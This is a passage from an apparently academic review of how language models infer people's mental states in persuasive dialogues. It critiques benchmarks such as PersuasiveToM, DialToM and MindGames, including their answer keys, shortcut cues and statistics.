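Dutt and colleagues compared how well each side's behaviour predicts the outcome. They trained a network to predict whether the persuadee would donate from the sequence of strategy labels in each dialogue, without the words. The network reached a macro-F1 of 0.588 with only the persuader's strategies, 0.618 with only the persuadee's resisting strategies, and 0.646 with both. In the negotiations, the buyer's strategies were much better than the seller's at predicting whether the seller would get a good price (0.618 against 0.462).

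The persuadee's labels have an advantage of only 0.03 in predicting donations, and part of it may come from persuadees announcing their decision. Self-assertion, which means refusing without giving a reason, had the strongest association with not donating of all seven strategies. A network given this label near the end of a dialogue could predict the outcome with little inference about a hidden state. A stricter test would stop each transcript before the persuadee gives an answer.

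Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used three language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns with 41 strategies, grouped into 11 categories. One of the models, Qwen3, also rated every persuadee turn for sentiment and interest in donating. The strategy categories alone predicted donation poorly. Given one dialogue that ended in a donation and one that did not, a statistical model using only these categories would identify the one that ended in a donation 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model using the persuadee's sentiment and interest, along with whether the persuader had used guilt or offered something in return, would be correct 67 percent of the time.

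What persuadees say is again more informative than what persuaders do, but not informative enough to identify who will donate. On a scale from 0 to 2, average interest was 1.24 in dialogues that led to a donation and 1.09 in those that did not. Many people who did not donate must have sounded about as interested as those who did. An expert checked 100 of the persuaders' turns and accepted 84 of the labels, but did not check the sentiment and interest ratings, which came from Qwen3 alone.

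The models also disagreed about which dialogues contained particular strategies, but still found the same pattern. Qwen3 detected attempts to induce guilt in 104 dialogues and the other two models in 35 and 36, and all three agreed on only 16. For each model, the donation rate was about 23 percentage points lower in the dialogues where it detected these attempts. Persuaders may turn to guilt once they sense a refusal coming. Consistent with this, the donation rate was 46 percent when guilt first appeared early in the conversation and 16 percent when it first appeared late. If so, the label for the persuader's strategy partly reflects the resistance the persuader perceived in the persuadee.

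### Naming the intention behind a remark

Resistance labels describe what a remark does to a persuasion attempt, while Sakurai and Miyao (2024), in *Evaluating Intention Detection Capability of Large Language Models in Persuasive Dialogues*, labelled what the speaker intends by it. They wrote 42 descriptions of intentions, such as "EE cites reason for not donating at all", where EE is the persuadee. Three crowd workers chose a description for each of 691 remarks from 30 of the donation dialogues, and at least two of the three agreed on 620 remarks. Sakurai and Miyao joined consecutive remarks with the same intention and turned the results into 549 multiple-choice questions with four answers each.

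GPT-4 answered 91 percent of the questions correctly, and a new group of people, voting in threes, got 93 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is mainly useful for understanding the test. Agreement between the original annotators was only 0.406 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Scores could still exceed 90 percent because the test left out remarks that split the annotators three ways, and because test-takers had to pick one intention out of four, with the wrong options drawn at random under certain rules. Sakurai and Miyao acknowledge that some questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a remark that sounds like criticism of the listener may also be meant to encourage a donation.

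GPT-4 did worst on remarks that threaten the other person's wish to be liked and admired, which persuadees do by voicing doubt or showing no interest. It was right on 62 percent of these, while people were right on 81 percent. But there were only 26 such remarks, so the gap is about five questions, and Sakurai and Miyao attribute most of GPT-4's errors on them to flaws in the questions.

Weaker models made the opposite mistake and inferred hidden motives where there probably were none. When one persuadee mentioned giving money to a church, ChatGPT and Llama 2 concluded that the person was reluctant to give to Save the Children as well. GPT-4 and the human judges interpreted the remark as a plain statement about the person's habits, and the persuadee later agreed to donate without difficulty.

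Many of the 42 intention labels are also close to descriptions of the remark itself. For example, a question about the charity can be labelled "EE asks ER questions about STC", where EE is the persuadee, ER the persuader and STC the charity. A model can choose this label correctly without inferring why the persuadee is asking.

### Readers with and without the video

Kappa and alpha compare annotators who all have the same transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, compared readings of a transcript with readings by people who could also watch what happened. The conversations were cooperative, and nobody was trying to persuade anyone. A searcher looked for coloured boxes while talking over an audio link with a director who had an incomplete map. Two people read the transcripts of six dialogues and noted, for each of 1,142 utterances, what each partner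 believed, wanted and had committed to doing. They then resolved every disagreement through discussion. Three language models made the same kind of notes. The reference answers came from people who also had video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen.

The human readers' agreed notes still differed from the video-based ones 1,578 times, or about 1.4 times per utterance. The notes from o3-mini and Gemma each differed 1,265 times, and those from Claude Sonnet 4 differed 3,398 times. The human readers' notes contained 233 beliefs that nothing in the evidence supported, compared with between 446 and 1,510 in each model's notes.

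These totals can't establish whether people or models did better, because language models did the counting. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the counts for one dialogue and found that the model judging the human notes was right only 52 percent of the time. If that rate held throughout, about 830 of the 1,578 differences would be real, which is still seven for every ten utterances. These readers agreed completely with each other, but their agreement did not make up for the information they couldn't see.

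Video is also better suited to a search than to a persuasive conversation. It can show which room the searcher is in, and so what the searcher probably believes about the boxes there. Video of Tom would add his expression and tone of voice, but it could not show whether he was weighing Ruth's offer. A persuadee also often has reasons to withhold his thoughts, unlike the searcher and director, who had good reason to share theirs.

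### "Where will my money go?"

Dutt and colleagues give this question as an example of resistance that looks innocent. They suggest that a persuadee can use the answer to say they would rather help children in their own country, and so refuse without embarrassment. Someone who has decided to give could equally ask it to find out what the money will do.

The question's label depends on the annotation scheme. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a language model to sort sentences into six moves in an argument, with separate labels for a neutral request for information and a challenge that demands a justification. In the entries below, the label for donation dialogues is Dutt and colleagues' own, and the others come from applying each scheme's definitions to the question.

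| Scheme | Likely label | Is it resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Question about the organisation | No |
| Dutt and colleagues, donations | Information inquiry | Yes |
| Dutt and colleagues, bargaining (a similar question about the goods) | Information inquiry | No |
| Tian and colleagues | None, or weighting attributes if the wording is suspicious | Depends on the wording |
| Sakurai and Miyao | Asks about the charity, or doubts it | Depends on the intention chosen |
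| *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* | "Question" or "why" | Only "why" is a challenge |

Two dialogues from the corpus show that both explanations occur. In one, printed by Dutt and colleagues, the persuadee asks where the money goes and whether it goes straight to the organisation, and is asking out of doubt, explaining that "some organisations do not divide the money properly". In the other, printed by Wang and colleagues, the persuadee asks whether the persuader has links to the charity and whether the donation comes out of their pay. This persuadee turns out to run a small aid organisation in the Philippines with a husband, and accepts the persuader's suggestion that each of them donate the full 30 cents. An annotator reading either dialogue only up to the persuadee's question could have labelled it as a question with complete confidence and still not have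 known whether it came from doubt.

Across many dialogues, the question is slight evidence that the persuadee will refuse. Dutt and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts refusal from how often a persuadee used each strategy, and information inquiry had a coefficient of 0.18. If the model used simple counts, each extra question multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.2. One more question would then raise a 46 percent chance of refusal to 51 percent. The persuader would learn more from the reply to a good answer, since an interested person has less reason to raise a new objection once they know where the money goes.

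An explicit yes can be a misleading sign of what a person intends. Wang and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of more than 0.70 on every category, and "agrees to donate" leaves little room for interpretation. Yet of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate in the dialogues they labelled, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Wang and colleagues report the 88 as 43 percent, although 88 of 236 is 37 percent. By either figure, more than a third of those who agreed gave nothing. Some may have agreed just to end the conversation, and others may have meant it until they had to type in an amount, but the transcript label is the same for both.

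## Benchmarks that question models about persuasive dialogues

Researchers also test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many benchmarks about persuasion use dialogues that a language model wrote, or use dialogues between people with an answer key that a language model produced.

### The questions in PersuasiveToM

Yu and colleagues built *PersuasiveToM* from DailyPersuasion, a collection of persuasive conversations that a language model wrote. They sampled 15 dialogues from each of 35 domains, 525 in total, and produced nearly 19,000 multiple-choice questions about them. The dialogues average about five turns. In the paper's example, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping.

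The table gives one paraphrased question of each type. The last two columns show the percentage of questions that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a group of people answered correctly.

| Question type | Example and correct answer | Options | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | Does Bob want Alice to join the tour? Yes | 2 | 98.75 | 100.00 |
| Persuadee's desire | Is Alice likely to join? Not likely | 3 | 50.10 | 84.62 |
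| Persuader's belief | What does Bob think Alice's attitude is? Hesitant | 4 | 89.49 | 92.31 |
| Persuadee's belief | What does Alice think Bob's attitude is? Enthusiastic | 4 | 80.03 | 87.91 |
| Persuader's intention | Why does Bob call the flowers rare? To make the tour feel unique or scarce | 6 | 46.02 | 78.02 |
| Persuadee's intention | What does Alice intend? To go shopping | 4 | 88.78 | 94.50 |
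| Strategy prediction | What will Bob do next? Emphasise rarity | 4 | 73.00 | 86.81 |
| Strategy judgement | Is emphasising rarity effective? Yes | 2 | 97.55 | 97.83 |

For questions about Bob's intention, Yu and colleagues always offer the same six answer options, based on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as scarcity and authority. For questions about Bob's next strategy, the wrong options are strategies from other turns of the same dialogue. For questions about beliefs, the correct answer is a word for the other speaker's tone, adapted from DailyPersuasion, and the wrong answers are a positive, a neutral and a negative word picked at random.

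DailyPersuasion did not include labels for the persuadee's desire, so three graduate students labelled 25 dialogues. Yu and colleagues then wrote instructions with examples for the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label the rest. Agreement on these labels was 0.76 (kappa) in a sample of 100 dialogues.

DeepSeek-V3 also extracted the persuadee's intentions and wrote the incorrect answer options for the questions about them. The sample sentences in its instructions are written from the persuader's point of view, such as "Mary wants excitement, so I'll appeal to her sense of adventure". If the rest of the material is similar, the answer key contains what the persuader has concluded about the persuadee. Many of the answers are also not intentions in Bratman's sense, which are plans someone has settled on. One sample answer is that Oliver is concerned about failure, which is a worry. GPT-4o's score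 of 88.78 percent on these questions is therefore weak evidence that it can tell what a persuadee has decided to do.

### A desire that changes

GPT-4o almost always identified what the persuader wanted, which stays the same throughout a dialogue. It did much worse on the persuadee's desire, which changes. When Yu and colleagues told it to think step by step, its score rose from 50.10 to 68.72 percent, still well below people's 84.62 percent. Without this instruction, some much smaller models did better than GPT-4o, including GPT-4o-mini at 70.72 percent.

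The errors cluster in the middle of the dialogues, where persuadees tend to hesitate. Persuadees tend to refuse clearly at the start and lean clearly toward agreement at the end. The distinctions can be fine. In the example, Alice first says the flowers sound interesting but she isn't sure they are worth giving up shopping for, and the answer key marks her as neutral. One turn later she says the tour sounds intriguing but she still wants to go shopping, and the key marks her as not likely to join.

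GPT-4o may have understood Alice better than its score on desire suggests. The questions about the persuader's belief ask what Bob thinks Alice's attitude is, and GPT-4o got 89.49 percent of those right. A model could show this pattern if it can tell that Alice seems hesitant but can't guess whether the answer key labels hesitation "neutral" or "not likely". The two scores are not strictly comparable, though, because the belief questions have different options.

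The human baseline also rests on little data. Three graduate students in computer science answered the questions, and their majority answer was used. Yu and colleagues report that the students answered questions on 50 dialogues, but at least one published figure can't be a share of 50. The students got every desire question right in 61.11 percent of dialogues, which fits 11 out of 18 or 22 out of 36. If it was 11 out of 18, the true rate for students like these could plausibly be between about 40 and 80 percent.

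### Getting a whole dialogue right

That 61.11 percent is a consistency score, Yu and colleagues' term for the share of dialogues in which every question about the persuadee's desire is answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 19.35 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can't follow how a persuadee's mental states develop.

However, a low consistency score can result from ordinary errors. There are 2,459 questions about the persuadee's desire, or about 4.7 per dialogue. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it will get a whole dialogue right with probability of about p^4.7. For GPT-4o-mini, this predicts a score of 0.7072^4.7, or about 20 percent, close to its actual score of 23.39 percent. Most of its apparent failure to follow a dialogue is therefore expected from a model that gets three in ten questions wrong.

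The same calculation, with 4.9 questions per dialogue for belief, gives the predictions in the next table. All figures are percentages and concern the persuadee.

| | Correct per question | Whole dialogues predicted | Whole dialogues observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, desire | 70.72 | 19.7 | 23.39 |
| GPT-4o, desire | 50.10 | 3.9 | 19.35 |
| GPT-4o step by step, desire | 68.72 | 17.3 | 6.57 |
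| People, desire | 84.62 | 45.7 | 61.11 |
| GPT-4o, belief | 80.03 | 33.5 | 36.19 |
| People, belief | 87.91 | 53.1 | 55.56 |

For belief, the calculation comes within three points of the observed scores for both GPT-4o and people, so the consistency score adds little to ordinary accuracy. The calculation doesn't fit GPT-4o's results on desire. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o got far more whole dialogues right than it would have if its errors were independent, so its errors were concentrated in some dialogues. With step-by-step reasoning, it made fewer errors overall but made at least one in 93 percent of dialogues. Perhaps most dialogues contain a hesitant turn that GPT-4o interprets differently from the answer key when it reasons at length. That would fit the cluster of errors in the middle, but Yu and colleagues' figures aren't enough to confirm it.

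### What the answer key stands for

The answer key sometimes seems inconsistent. After Bob talks about the garden's history, Alice goes from "neutral" to "not likely to join", yet the key lists mentioning the history as an effective strategy. Its answers about persuaders' intentions are also debatable. In another dialogue, Bob praises Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o answered that he was offering benefits, but the key's answer is that he was making the trip seem unique or scarce. Yu and colleagues suggest that training for politeness biases models toward GPT-4o's answer, but a careful human reader could also choose it.

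The main problem is that Alice is an invented character, so nobody held the beliefs in question, and a better answer key would not change that. For desire, a model's score measures how closely its interpretation matches that of DeepSeek-V3, which followed instructions meant to reproduce three students' judgements. A low score can still be informative, because a model that misses hesitation in plain text will probably miss it in real conversations. A high score is less informative because Tom can say "I'll think about it" to hide a decision he has already made, whereas Alice has no decision to hide.

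### States written before the dialogue

Researchers can decide characters' mental states before a dialogue is written, so that they don't have to infer them from the finished text. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build DynToM, a benchmark about everyday conversations. For each of 1,100 pairs of characters, GPT-4-Turbo planned how one character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions would develop over five linked scenes, and what would cause each change. It then wrote dialogues to match the plan. Annotators removed plans and scenes that seemed incoherent or implausible.

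Each of the 78,100 questions is about either a state in one scene or how a state changed. In one example, the hairdresser Angela is concerned about a friend who is unhappy at work, and a month later she is more worried. GPT-4o correctly answered 91.7 percent of the questions about emotions in a single scene, slightly more than people did. On questions about changes in emotion, it scored 45.8 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for people. Its score over all questions was 64.0 percent, compared with an average of 77.7 percent for ten graduate students, whose scores varied widely.

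Accuracy dipped in the middle here as well, but Xiao and colleagues traced part of the dip to the amount of text. When they extended the sequence to seven scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy on the change from the third scene to the fourth was 26 percent. When they deleted the scenes after the fourth, it rose to 47 percent, although the characters' states in the remaining scenes were the same. Text length is less likely to explain the dip in *PersuasiveToM*, whose dialogues are only a few hundred words long. A benchmark about change over time needs this kind of check before its results count as evidence of how well models infer mental states.

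*ToMATO*, by Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, contains 5,400 questions about 753 conversations between two copies of the language model Llama 3. The copies played characters with different goals and personalities, in scenarios that included persuasion. Before each remark, a character had to write a thought that began with a phrase such as "I want" or "I think that she feels". The other character saw only the remark, and the hidden thoughts served as the correct answers to the questions.

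Hiding the thoughts and goals made misunderstandings more common. Human judges found that one character had misread the other in 51 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent when both could see everything. Misreadings are useful for testing because a model has to distinguish what Bob thinks Alice feels from what she actually feels. GPT-4o mini correctly identified a character's intention 80.1 percent of the time, but identified the other character's mistaken belief about that intention only 47.4 percent of the time. People scored 96.9 and 78.1 percent, respectively, on these questions.

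This answer key has an advantage over a reader's label because the thought comes before the remark and can differ from it. For example, a character can think "I want to leave" and say something polite. But a model wrote the thoughts to fit a role, and there is no evidence that people's thoughts relate to their remarks in the same way. Shinoda and colleagues also warn that the comparison between models is unfair. The best model scored 77.9 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for people, and it was a newer version of Llama, the model family that had written the thoughts.

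### Conversations between people

Real conversations contain things a scriptwriting model might leave out, such as persuadees who are never persuaded. Chan and colleagues' *NegotiationToM* (2024) has about 13,000 questions about real conversations in which people bargain over food, water and firewood. Bargaining suits this kind of test because an experimenter can tell each person in advance which goods to value most, and so knows part of what they want without having to infer it. Yu and colleagues object that bargaining over a few fixed goods leaves out much of the psychology of persuasion. Someone can trade firewood for water without changing their mind about anything.

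*RecToM*, by Li, Shi and Deng, uses 336 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. In 253 of them, the listener turns down a film and later accepts a different one. In the other 83, the listener accepts none, so a model can't assume that the conversation will end in agreement. Annotators recorded who suggested each film, whether the listener had seen it, and whether the listener liked the film or the suggestion. A question about the recommender's belief combines these facts, so a model has to get all of them right.

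GPT-4o predicted whether the listener was likely to watch a film with 92.27 percent accuracy, compared with 98.25 percent for people. It scored 74.74 percent on the recommender's beliefs, while people scored 96.84 percent. Intentions were hardest, where a remark can have several and the model has to find them all. With 16 detailed categories for the listener's intentions, GPT-4o scored only 28.84 percent. People scored 59.92 percent, so they also often disagreed with the answer key. Accuracy rose considerably when Li, Shi and Deng merged the models' detailed answers into broader categories. The models often identified roughly what a speaker was doing but chose the wrong one of several similar labels.

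The answer key still depends on what the listeners said, because the annotators could not find out whether anyone later watched a film.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses several collections of human conversations, including the donation dialogues from *Persuasion for Good*. It tests inferring a state separately from predicting what follows from it. In the first task, a model reads part of a dialogue and picks from four options the persuadee's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the persuader. In the second, it gets a description of all six states without the dialogue and picks the real continuation from four candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the donation dialogues.

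| Model | Inferring the state | Picking the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.78 | 86.96 |
| GPT-5 | 95.28 | 16.85 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.82 | 10.33 |
| Llama 8B | 34.51 | 10.33 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

Newer models have since replaced these, and Google withdrew the tested version of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. The scores for inferring states already leave little room for improvement, and nobody could score as high on remarks as ambiguous as Tom's.

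The answer to one of the printed questions is easy to find in the dialogue. A persuadee says giving half of a two-dollar payment would be fair, then agrees that both speakers will give a dollar. The correct answer to the question about intention is "I will donate $1 to Save The Children". GPT-4o wrote this answer and the three wrong ones, and human verifiers checked them. The donation corpus also records how much each persuadee privately decided to give, which would be a better test of intention, but the answer key doesn't use that amount.

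Ordinary readers got only 24 percent correct on the same task with the donation dialogues. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to lapses in concentration and to wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. Neither explanation fits the question about the dollar very well, because when the three readers of an item were wrong, they had nearly always picked the same wrong option. Such agreement, combined with accuracy no better than chance, could mean that the readers found the questions hard in the same way or that they saw the options in a different order from the answer key. Until someone rules out a difference in order, the low score isn't good evidence that models infer mental states better than people do.

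### From a state to the next remark

Yadav and colleagues interpret the gap between their two tasks to mean that most models can name a mental state but can't work out what a person in that state would do. Most models scored below the 25 percent that guessing would give, so the wrong options, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble the real continuation, must have misled them.

The same mental state can lead to different remarks, though. In one printed item, the persuadee intends to give a dollar, feels good about it and trusts the persuader. In one continuation, the persuadee remembers how a children's group at church collected coins for the charity. In another, the persuadee finds it reassuring that the money is going somewhere meaningful. The church memory appears to be the real continuation, because the persuadee has just mentioned knowing the charity since childhood. A model that hasn't seen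 the dialogue can't know this, and the other continuation fits the description at least as well.

Another experiment by Yadav and colleagues suggests that models can relate states to behaviour. They replaced the description with one that contradicted the dialogue and added "none of the above" to the options. GPT-5 correctly rejected all four continuations in 90.22 percent of the donation items. A general preference for "none of the above" doesn't explain this result, because in a separate check GPT-5 chose it only 1 percent of the time when one of the continuations was right. GPT-5 could usually tell when a state and a conversation didn't fit, but it had trouble choosing between several conversations that might fit.

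Missing context can't be the whole explanation, however. In a sample of 100 items from all the collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 27.9 to 65.0 percent when it could also read the earlier dialogue, but GPT-5 still scored only 22.5 percent. Without the earlier dialogue, a professional counsellor got all 20 items in another sample right, and a second expert, one of the researchers, got 80 percent, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Those 20 items came from counselling sessions, so these results don't show that an expert could do the same with the donation dialogues.

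*ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models infer a persuadee's states and then write the next persuasive message, instead of picking a continuation. It used the dialogues in *PersuasiveToM* to produce two versions of each situation, based on the two routes in the elaboration likelihood model. In the central version, the model received facts and counterarguments to use. In the peripheral version, it received cues such as an appeal to experts or to what other people do. The model also had to write for either an analytical reader or one with little time.

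Each model first stated what both speakers believed, wanted and intended, and chose one of four strategies. It then wrote a message, either with or without access to its own inferences. Another language model rated how much the message would shift the persuadee's attitude, from 0 (unlikely to help) to 2 (a strong effect).

| Model | Correct strategy | Fit of inferences to dialogue and reader (0–2) | Rated shift without inferences | Rated shift with inferences |
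|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 61% | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53% | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Every model wrote slightly higher-rated messages when it could see its own inferences, and the gains were more consistent in the peripheral version. But models that made better inferences did not reliably write more persuasive messages. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, made much poorer inferences than ChatGPT-5.2, but its messages received nearly the same rating. Claude Sonnet 4's inferences were almost as good as ChatGPT-5.2's, but its messages received about half the rating.

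The inferences also had the side effect that a message meant to rely on evidence could become better suited to the reader by relying on cues instead, and giving models their inferences did not consistently prevent this. Researchers who look only at the rated shift would miss the difference, though the elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on cues will be less durable.

No persuadee read these messages. The rated shift is one model's guess about how a fictional character would react, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues state that they did not compare the ratings with human judgements. In their printed example, John says he isn't sure that online privacy is relevant to his job interview, but his recorded belief is that prevention is better than repair and his recorded wish is for a simple checklist, which would both suit the person persuading him better. The printed instructions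 for rating a message also reverse the two roles, since they call for a rating of how far it would move the persuader toward the persuadee's suggestion.

### Shortcuts

A model can also reach the right answer by using clues that have nothing to do with mental states, as Ullman argued in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In a standard puzzle, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what she believes is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate, but it gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn. It seems to have recognised the type of puzzle without working out what Sam could see.

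In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wider range of tasks and concluded that the models' abilities were not robust and relied partly on superficial cues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) addresses part of this criticism with stricter scoring. Each of its 40 tasks has eight versions, including some in which the character's belief is true, and a model gets credit only if it solves all eight. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks. A model that always answered "chocolate" would fail under this rule, so GPT-4 must have been sensitive to at least some of what the characters knew. The rule works because the versions differ in exactly the fact that should change the answer. *PersuasiveToM*'s consistency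 score also requires a full set of correct answers, but its questions follow a single dialogue and don't test whether a model's answer would change if such a fact did.

Shinoda and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from the answer options in *ToMATO*. The wrong options are other thoughts that the same character had in the same conversation, so the options resemble each other in style and subject. They counted the words that appeared in correct options significantly more or less often than chance would predict. These made up 1.16 percent of the vocabulary in *ToMATO*, compared with 3.34 to 6.04 percent in three other benchmarks. A program that chose the option sharing the most words with the question got 36.8 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

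*PersuasiveToM*'s belief questions have a shortcut that a count of single words might not reveal. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, of which one is positive, one neutral and one negative. If the options are "excited", "indifferent", "annoyed" and "doubtful", the correct answer must be "annoyed" or "doubtful", because only one wrong answer is negative. Someone who noticed this could get about half of the questions right without reading the dialogue, provided that the words fall clearly into the three groups. Yu and colleagues report a score of 25 percent for guessing.

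The strategy questions allow a similar shortcut. The wrong options come from other turns of the same dialogue, so late in a conversation the persuader has already used most of them. A model can rule those out by assuming that persuaders seldom repeat themselves, without considering how the persuadee feels. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o used either shortcut, but testing models on the options without the dialogue would show how much the shortcuts raise scores.

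A model's tendency to answer yes can also raise or lower its score, depending on how often yes is correct. In *RecToM*, all five models scored between 32 and 39 percent when judging whether a strategy would be effective, while people scored above 96 percent. On average, the models answered yes about 93 percent of the time. The published error rates imply that the correct answer was no in roughly 69 percent of cases, so a program that always said yes, with no understanding of the persuadee, would have scored about 31 percent. In *ToMELP*, the answer key marks 1,257 of 1,829 strategies as effective, so the same program would score 69 percent.

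A model can answer a question about a change correctly and still be wrong about the states involved. Xiao and colleagues grouped each question about a change with the questions about the states before and after it. In 8 to 16 percent of the groups, GPT-4o was right about the change but wrong about at least one of the states. If only the change question were scored, it would get credit for answering that Angela's feelings had changed even if it gave the wrong answer about what they were before.

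Yadav and colleagues withheld the dialogue from their second task so that models couldn't match continuations by topic. They checked this by replacing the similar wrong continuations with passages from unrelated conversations. GPT-5's score on the donation dialogues rose from 16.85 to 61.96 percent, which suggests that topic had been little help with the original options.

Other clues to the answers remained. Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning about the counselling items to a weaker model, Mistral 24B, after masking references to the answer options. Mistral's score rose from 5.88 to 60 percent, which they take as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro had worked out how mental states lead to actions. But in one printed extract, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that in datasets of this kind "the mental state description represents the interpretation of the correct conversation segment", and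 then favoured the continuation whose wording most closely mirrored the stated belief. Matching wording in this way could work on many tests built from transcripts, but it needs a written description of what the person believes, which a persuader talking to Tom wouldn't have.

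## Experiments in which the persuader must find out what the other person thinks

Benchmarks such as the one by Yu and colleagues test models on persuasive dialogues that are already over, so a model's answers can't affect what Alice says next. If Ruth can't tell whether Tom is worried about the hours or about losing his Saturdays, though, she can ask him. She has to decide what to ask, when she knows enough, and what she could tell him that would make a difference.

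*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) objects that most tests of theory of mind make the model a spectator, and that a spectator can often predict behaviour without understanding its causes. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the participant has to say where she will look for it. A participant could answer correctly by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally.

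Planning theory of mind means using a causal model of another person's mind to choose what to ask and say to change it. With such a model, Ruth could predict that telling Tom about the parking will achieve nothing if he is hesitating because of his children. Developmental psychologists have tested something similar by asking children to pick the argument that suits a particular listener. Those tasks offer only a few options, so they are too easy to reveal differences between adults.

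### The MindGames task

Moore and colleagues use a game called MindGames, in which a persuader and a persuadee discuss three proposals by typed message. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. In a scenario about AI policy, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. Each player likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. A proposal gains a point for raising something the player likes or lowering something the player dislikes, and loses a point for the opposite.

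The persuader knows all nine facts, while the persuadee knows only five. The persuader wins if the persuadee chooses the persuader's preferred proposal. In every game, the persuadee initially prefers a different proposal but would switch to the persuader's after learning two particular facts. After learning all four missing facts, the persuadee would choose the third proposal, so the persuader loses by saying nothing or by revealing everything.

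In the game below, the persuadee likes all three attributes and the persuader wants proposal A. The persuadee doesn't have the four facts marked with an asterisk, which come from Moore and colleagues' example. The other five facts are invented to complete the sums.

| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust | Score at the start | Score after two disclosures | Score with all nine facts |
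|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1* | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuadee starts out preferring C. If the persuader discloses that A speeds up development, A ties with C, but a persuadee who keeps their first choice in a tie won't switch. To put A ahead, the persuader must also disclose that C reduces safety. If the persuader then adds that B raises both speed and trust, the persuadee will switch to B.

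The two facts that will work depend on what the persuadee likes and already knows. In the revealed condition, the persuader's screen shows these preferences and this knowledge, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about them or infer them. Moore and colleagues therefore treat above-chance success in the hidden condition as the sign of planning theory of mind.

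They estimate chance by imagining a persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some. This persuader wins by disclosing both useful facts and neither of the two harmful ones:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the probability that the disclosures then include both useful facts. The product is highest, at 7.5 percent, with six disclosures.

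### Games against a rational bot

In the first experiment, the persuadee was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score given what it had learned, so rhetoric could not affect its choice. GPT-4o classified each incoming message as disclosing a fact, asking what the bot knew or liked, or neither, and the bot gave a scripted reply. The bot took every disclosed fact as true and answered questions truthfully, but it never volunteered information.

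Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had already used this game to test 124 people and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The model won 78 percent of revealed games, compared with 22 percent for people. People won 29 percent of hidden games, 11 points more than o1-preview, which did not do significantly better than a 10 percent baseline. In its first message, the model disclosed 2.3 facts on average, while people disclosed 0.5.

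The 2026 experiment used the same human results and tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. o3 won 65 percent of revealed games but only 6 percent of hidden ones. In the hidden games, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions about what the bot knew or liked and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts.

By the formula above, a persuader who disclosed five or six facts at random would win about 7 percent of games, so o3's disclosures worked no better than random ones. One who disclosed two or three at random would win between 2 and 5 percent. People disclosed about that many and won 29 percent, so at least some of them must have chosen their facts well.

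In one of the hidden games that Moore and colleagues print, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and increasing public trust. The bot disliked both effects. o3 made much the same pitch in its first three messages and asked about the bot's preferences only in its fourth. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was far larger than its other effects, although effects in the game have no sizes, and the bot did not switch.

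Some people won the game every time and others never won. Players did no better when the screen showed the bot's knowledge and preferences, which suggests that finding these out was not their main difficulty. A player may have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many people struggled to read and understand the instructions fully.

### Games against people

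In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. They were told which attributes to like and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In the third, people acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues had estimated from a survey before the game. Nobody knew during the game whether the other player was a person or o3.

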